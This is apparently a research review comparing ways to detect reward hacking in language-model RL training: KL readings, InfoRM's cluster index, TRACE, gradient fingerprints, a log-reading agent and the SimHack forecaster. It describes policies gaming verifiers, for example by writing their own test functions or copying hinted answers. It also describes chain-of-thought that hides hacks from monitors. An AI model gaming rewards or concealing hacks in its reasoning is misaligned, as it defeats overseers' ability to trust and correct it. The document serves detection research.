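The mechanism requires a hack that the policy can find without reasoning about it. When the policy has to work out the hack in its chain of thought, rewarding the hack also reinforces the reasoning that led to it, and Golechha and colleagues expect this reinforcement to outweigh the KL term. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini to come up with exploits for environments with known flaws, and the models could almost always do so without any reasoning. The test did not estimate how often the models would use these exploits.

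Golechha and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and are unsure how much it matters for commercial training. They used three fixed hacks that were easy to carry out and worked on every problem. More advanced models may already reason more faithfully, and developers may have removed the simplest loopholes from their training tasks. It is also unclear how many developers still use a KL penalty. The post lists DeepSeek and Kimi among the developers that use one or an equivalent term, which conflicts with Lambert's account of recent Kimi models.

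Golechha and colleagues note that length penalties and entropy terms can also shape the chain of thought, so dropping the KL penalty doesn't remove every pressure on it. Training a model to match another model's token probabilities on responses the trained model generates can shape it too, as in the final stage of DeepSeek-V4's training. Golechha and colleagues argue that a company claiming not to optimise its models' reasoning should disclose whether it uses terms like these.

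The policies that reasoned openly about their hacks had significantly higher rates of misaligned behaviour on other tests than the policies whose reasoning concealed them. Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model which reasons openly about hacking may absorb the behaviour more deeply. If so, the runs that are easiest to monitor may also produce more misaligned models.

### Measuring KL while leaving the reasoning alone

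For detection, the choice of whether to penalise KL matters less than the choice of whether to measure it.

| Set-up | KL reading | Effect of the KL term on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on all tokens | Available | Favours reasoning like the original model's |
| Penalty on final output only | Available | Less unfaithful reasoning, but not none |
| No penalty, no reference model | Missing | None |
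| No penalty, saved responses scored separately | Available | None |

A developer who sets β to zero and accepts the software's defaults loses the KL reading but may keep a chain of thought that mentions hacks. Scoring saved responses restores the reading with little compute and puts no pressure on the reasoning during training. Some of that pressure could return if the developer then keeps the finished run with the lowest KL. In the Olmo experiments, reasoning that concealed hacks stayed closer to the original model, so this choice could favour a policy that hides its hacks over one that describes them.

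## Other warning signals and how they compare with KL

A developer who saves responses during training can compute warning signals besides KL. Most are designed to detect some trait of reward hacking itself, whereas KL measures any movement away from the reference policy.

### Outliers in a reward model's representation

The Cluster Separation Index (CSI), which Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *InfoRM*, is the warning signal most similar to KL. Like KL, it measures distance from the starting model, but it uses a reward model's internal representation of responses rather than their probabilities. The reward model compresses each response into a short vector, 128 numbers long in the best version, and calculates the reward from that vector alone. Training penalises information in the vector that doesn't help to predict preferences.

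To compute the index, Miao and colleagues group the current policy's vectors into clusters. They then find the distance dᵢ from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the starting model. If cluster i contains nᵢ responses,

CSI = Σ nᵢ·dᵢ

KL can be much less sensitive than the index to a small group of odd responses. If 950 of 1,000 responses form a cluster at a distance of 0.5 and the other 50 form one at a distance of 20, the index is (950 × 0.5) + (50 × 20) = 1,475, and the small cluster contributes about two-thirds of it. A hack that grows from 0.1 to 5 per cent of responses can add as little as 0.15 nats to KL.

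When Miao and colleagues trained a policy against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. On all 16 datasets they checked, the index made similar jumps when outliers appeared. This agreement proves little, because the index measures outliers. The link to over-optimisation depends on GPT-4's judgements of individual responses, and most of the responses it judged over-optimised were outliers. The evidence is mainly plots, which don't give a false-alarm rate.

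Miao and colleagues also propose stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times the average of its earlier changes. A slow, steady rise would never trigger this rule. They acknowledge that the signal comes with some delay.

The index works only with a reward model of this kind, since outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation are often harmless. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures the same outliers by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the starting model's responses spread in each direction. Either version would be awkward in RLVR, because a developer would have to train a reward model just for monitoring, and its compressed vector might discard whatever distinguishes a working program from one that only passes the tests.

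### How early the reasoning earns the reward

Exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) use this idea to build a detector called TRACE. They cut a chain of thought at several points, force the policy to answer immediately at each one, and record the average reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. The score is 0.1 if forced answers always fail until 90 per cent of the reasoning is in place and always pass after that, and 0.9 if they always pass from the 10 per cent mark.

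TRACE flags a response if its score exceeds the initial policy's average score. It needs no labelled hacks, but it needs the verifier and extra sampling. In mathematics, the model is made to answer five times at each point where its reasoning is cut off. TRACE also assumes that the initial policy doesn't hack.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues tested TRACE on mathematics problems with the correct answer disguised as a problem number, and on coding problems with a solution in the prompt. They identified hacks by replacing the correct hint with a wrong one and checking whether the policy then failed. They scored detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, TRACE scored close to 1 in mathematics, while a much larger model reading the chain of thought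 scored about 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model below 0.1.

In the same study, Wang, Joshi and colleagues compared TRACE directly with KL. They trained one policy on mathematics problems with the loophole and another without it. The TRACE score rose sharply when the first policy began to hack, and stayed low for the second. KL and response length rose in much the same way in both runs, so neither distinguished the policy that hacked from the one that didn't.

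This is direct evidence against using KL as a warning signal for hacking, but it is narrow. Copying a number from the prompt requires only a small change in behaviour, which could easily fail to show up in an average KL. The comparison is also visual, with no accuracy score for KL and no test of a particular threshold.

TRACE can also fail. Under one loophole, the smallest coding policy learned to skip its reasoning, so TRACE had none to cut. A policy that reasons at length about easy problems gets a high score even when it isn't hacking. Because TRACE uses only the policy and the verifier, Moya and colleagues' theorem about training logs applies to it too, and it can work only where hacks are easier than solutions.

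Wang, Joshi and colleagues also used TRACE scores to look for loopholes. They sorted responses into two groups by score and asked a language model to compare them. The model identified the disguised answers, but they had already told it in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning, so the result is weak evidence that TRACE can uncover a loophole nobody suspects.

### Gradient fingerprints

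In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) represent each response by the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make it more likely. They compute this gradient on small adapters in the five layers that change the model's internal activations most, compress it to 1,024 numbers, and scale it to a length of 1.

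The scaling discards the gradient's size, but this loses little information here because average sizes early in mathematics training were 0.23 for hacks and 0.24 for other responses. Ackermann and colleagues tracked a different quantity, the gradient norm of the whole training objective rather than of one response.

An algorithm then sorts the fingerprints into two clusters, and someone has to decide which one contains the hacks. Wang, Pham and colleagues used a strong language model in place of a human expert to judge the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster, so the method needs 32 judgements at each checkpoint.

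Fingerprints detected hacks earlier than TRACE. On the mathematics task with disguised answers, their F1 scores were 0.77, 0.76 and 0.67 at steps 5, 10 and 15, while TRACE reached at most 0.53 in the early steps. The fingerprint score fell to 0.16 at step 20, when hacks made up 92 per cent of responses; the clustering algorithm tends to form clusters of more equal size. On coding problems and multiple-choice logic questions, fingerprints scored about 0.8 and TRACE about 0.6.

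These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what share of the responses were hacks. On the logic questions, hacks made up 78 per cent of responses by step 30. A detector that flagged every response at that point would have an F1 of 0.88, if F1 is calculated in the usual way with hacks as the positive class. The comparison with TRACE is still informative because both methods were tested on the same responses.

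The labels are also rough. In coding, the language model judged almost all the sampled responses from the "honest" cluster to be honest, but tests with wrong hints indicated that only 55 to 59 per cent of that cluster was honest, compared with about 9 per cent of the other cluster.

Even so, the fingerprints were good enough to improve training. Wang, Pham and colleagues used them to filter the accepted responses of a mathematics policy that had partly learned to hack its reward, then fine-tuned the policy on those that remained. True accuracy reached 37.1 per cent, compared with 35.0 per cent after filtering with TRACE and 32.0 per cent after random selection. Continuing the original training would have lowered accuracy to 5.7 per cent.

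The method is slow, which may limit how often developers can use it. Wang, Pham and colleagues report an average of 2.8 minutes per response, so 200 responses would take over nine hours without parallel processing. A reference model can score that many in well under a minute.

### An agent that reads the training log

A policy that exploits a judge model's biases often leaves visible traces, such as a stock phrase that appears in more and more responses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can use such traces to tell when hacking began. In the paper's environment, CHERRL, a judge model scores responses against a rubric, and a second judge adds 0.5 if a response contains a planted feature, such as particular words or praise of itself. The score without this bonus serves as the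 true reward.

Hacking onset was defined as the first step by which the average bonus and the share of high-scoring responses with the planted feature had each passed its threshold. The onset used for each run was the most common result across 12 pairs of thresholds. Six of the eight runs developed hacking, with onsets between steps 68 and 478.

The agent has access to prompts, responses, scores and rubrics, but not the true reward. It compares early and late responses, guesses at a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears, and searches the steps where the count rises. Its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. The largest error, 82 steps, came in a run where the 12 threshold pairs gave onsets up to 142 steps apart. A general-purpose coding agent running the same language model was off by 33 steps on average. Monitors that read chains of thought at fixed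 intervals missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

The agent costs only about five cents per run, but it works on finished runs, so its accuracy at dating the onset of hacking doesn't show how soon it would raise an alarm during training. All six test runs contained hacking, so they can't be used to estimate its false-alarm rate. In an exploratory run, an agent with a different language model compared only the first and last checkpoints and placed the onset at step 631 instead of 116.

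CHERRL may also help explain why some hacks take hold sooner. Wang, Hao and colleagues measured how strongly each planted feature was associated with good responses in the first 60 steps, before hacking began. They used an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in good responses than in poor ones. The three features with ratios above 0.9 took hold by step 116, and the two with ratios below 0.6 only after step 450. The researchers suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good responses that happen to contain it. This pattern is plausible but not established, because it rests on only six runs.

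### SimHack: forecasting onset before training

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tries to predict hacking onset before a run begins. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks. Its simulator tracks how often the policy would solve, hack or fail each training problem, and doesn't measure distance from the reference policy.

To build and test it, they trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems. The dataset covers 325 runs under 33 recipes, with more than 19 million responses, and took about 9,000 GPU hours. In most runs, the policy could earn the reward by writing its own run_tests() function, much as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. In the other 20 runs, it could earn the reward by hard-coding the answers to example tests that appeared in the prompt.

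For each problem, the simulator starts from the probabilities of a correct response, a hack and anything else. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva estimate these by sampling the initial policy, up to 1,024 times per problem. The simulator converts them to log-odds:

z_correct = log(p_correct / p_other)

z_hack = log(p_hack / p_other)

Training adds an offset, Δ, to each. At every simulated step, the program takes the next problems in the recipe's order, draws random outcomes from their current probabilities, and gives each outcome an advantage as GRPO would. It then updates the offsets for every problem, including those outside the batch. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

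new Δ = (1 + ηA)·Δ + ηb

where η is the learning rate. The term b pushes a behaviour up or down directly, while A amplifies or dampens the change so far. Both depend on the sampled outcomes and on learned values for how strongly success or hacking on one problem affects behaviour on another. Li and colleagues derived interactions of this kind from theory, whereas SimHack estimates them from earlier runs.

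Suppose the initial policy solves a problem 20 per cent of the time and hacks it 1 per cent of the time. If training raises the log-odds of a correct response by 0.5 and of a hack by 3, both relative to responses that are neither, the probabilities become 25 and 15 per cent.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model under a single recipe. They then simulated eight recipes for the larger model 100 times each and compared these forecasts with real runs.

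| Forecast | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the forecasts put all eight recipes in the right order. Surprisingly, a simulator fitted to a smaller model did better than five real runs of the recipe in question, but five runs give a noisy estimate. Two sets of five runs that differed only in random seed had median onsets about a quarter apart on average.

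One of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate, makes both average errors look smaller because both methods had an error of exactly zero on it. This is probably because almost none of its runs reached onset, and Deng, Bie and Ponomareva assign the final step to any run that doesn't. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 per cent. SimHack was also hardly better than five real runs at predicting the point by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. That point matters more to a developer who wants a safe place to stop.

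The ten small runs took about 133 GPU hours in total, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. The simulator therefore saves computation when a developer wants to compare more than about three recipes. It needs an existing detector for the hack, so it can't forecast a loophole that nobody has found. The target recipes must also use the same pool of problems.

### What moves the onset

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva found a case in which the policy with the higher initial hacking rate took substantially longer to reach onset, so a higher initial rate does not always mean earlier onset. They also found that the same initial policy could reach onset at very different steps, depending on the recipe.

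Sampling more responses per problem led to earlier onset. If a policy hacks once in a thousand responses, a group of 16 has a 1.6 per cent chance of containing a hack, and a group of 64 has a 6.2 per cent chance. Larger groups are therefore more likely to contain a hack that training can reinforce. A lower learning rate delayed onset, and appears to have kept almost all runs from reaching it.

Hacking also began earlier when training started with easy problems, a common practice, than under many other problem orders. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva suggest that this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when few correct responses compete with the hacks. They used the simulator to choose four orders that should delay hacking, then trained real models with those orders. On average, hacking began 96.6 per cent later than under four ordinary orders, and accuracy before it began was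 4.7 per cent higher in relative terms.

### What this implies for a single KL threshold

These results give onset in training steps, so they don't rule out a KL threshold. A lower learning rate also slows the policy's movement away from the reference, so two runs with different learning rates might reach onset at different steps but at a similar KL. KL would then be a better guide than the step count.

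A single KL threshold is harder to apply across different problem orders and group sizes, because these can change what the policy learns as well as how fast it moves. An order that nearly doubles the time before hacking begins gives the policy longer to learn legitimate solutions, and probably lets it move further from the reference first. A threshold measured with easy problems first would then stop this run too early, while one measured on this run would stop the easy-first run too late. A developer would probably have to measure the threshold again after changing the order.

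The initial hacking rate can't set the threshold either, because it determines only the minimum KL at which hacking can become dominant, and real policies also move away from the reference policy for reasons other than hacking.

*SimHack* does not test any of this. Its runs used a KL coefficient of 0.001 by default and 0.01 in some cases, but the paper doesn't report how the coefficient affected onset or what KL the policies reached. The simulator has no separate term for the penalty, so forecasting the effect of a different coefficient would probably require new reference runs.

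The data needed for a test may already exist. If the logs of these penalised runs include KL, researchers could plot hacking against KL across hundreds of runs without training another model.

### Comparisons on the same runs

None of these studies tests all the signals on the same runs. Wang, Joshi and colleagues come closest to comparing KL with another signal, as they plot both KL and TRACE scores. Wang, Pham and colleagues compared fingerprints, TRACE and a chain-of-thought monitor on the same checkpoints but left out KL, although their logic runs used a KL penalty. The CHERRL comparison of log-reading agents and monitors also leaves out KL. The accuracy figures below come from different tasks and measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

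| Signal | What it needs | When it can warn | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL reading | Reference model | During training, but no established threshold for hacking | No score; rose alike with and without hacking in one comparison |
| Cluster Separation Index | Special reward model, responses from the starting model | As outliers appear, with some delay | Mainly plots, on 16 datasets |
| TRACE | Verifier, forced answers, an initial policy that doesn't hack | Once hacking begins | F1 near 1 in mathematics and about 0.6 in coding |
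| Gradient fingerprints | Model gradients, 32 judged responses per checkpoint | While hacks are still a minority | F1 of 0.67 to 0.77 in early mathematics training, about 0.8 elsewhere |
| Log-reading agent | Prompts, responses, scores and rubrics from the whole run | After training, as tested | Onset within 20 steps on average, over six runs |
| SimHack | Earlier runs with labelled hacks, samples from the initial policy | Before training | 11.3% error in median onset, rank correlation 0.85 |
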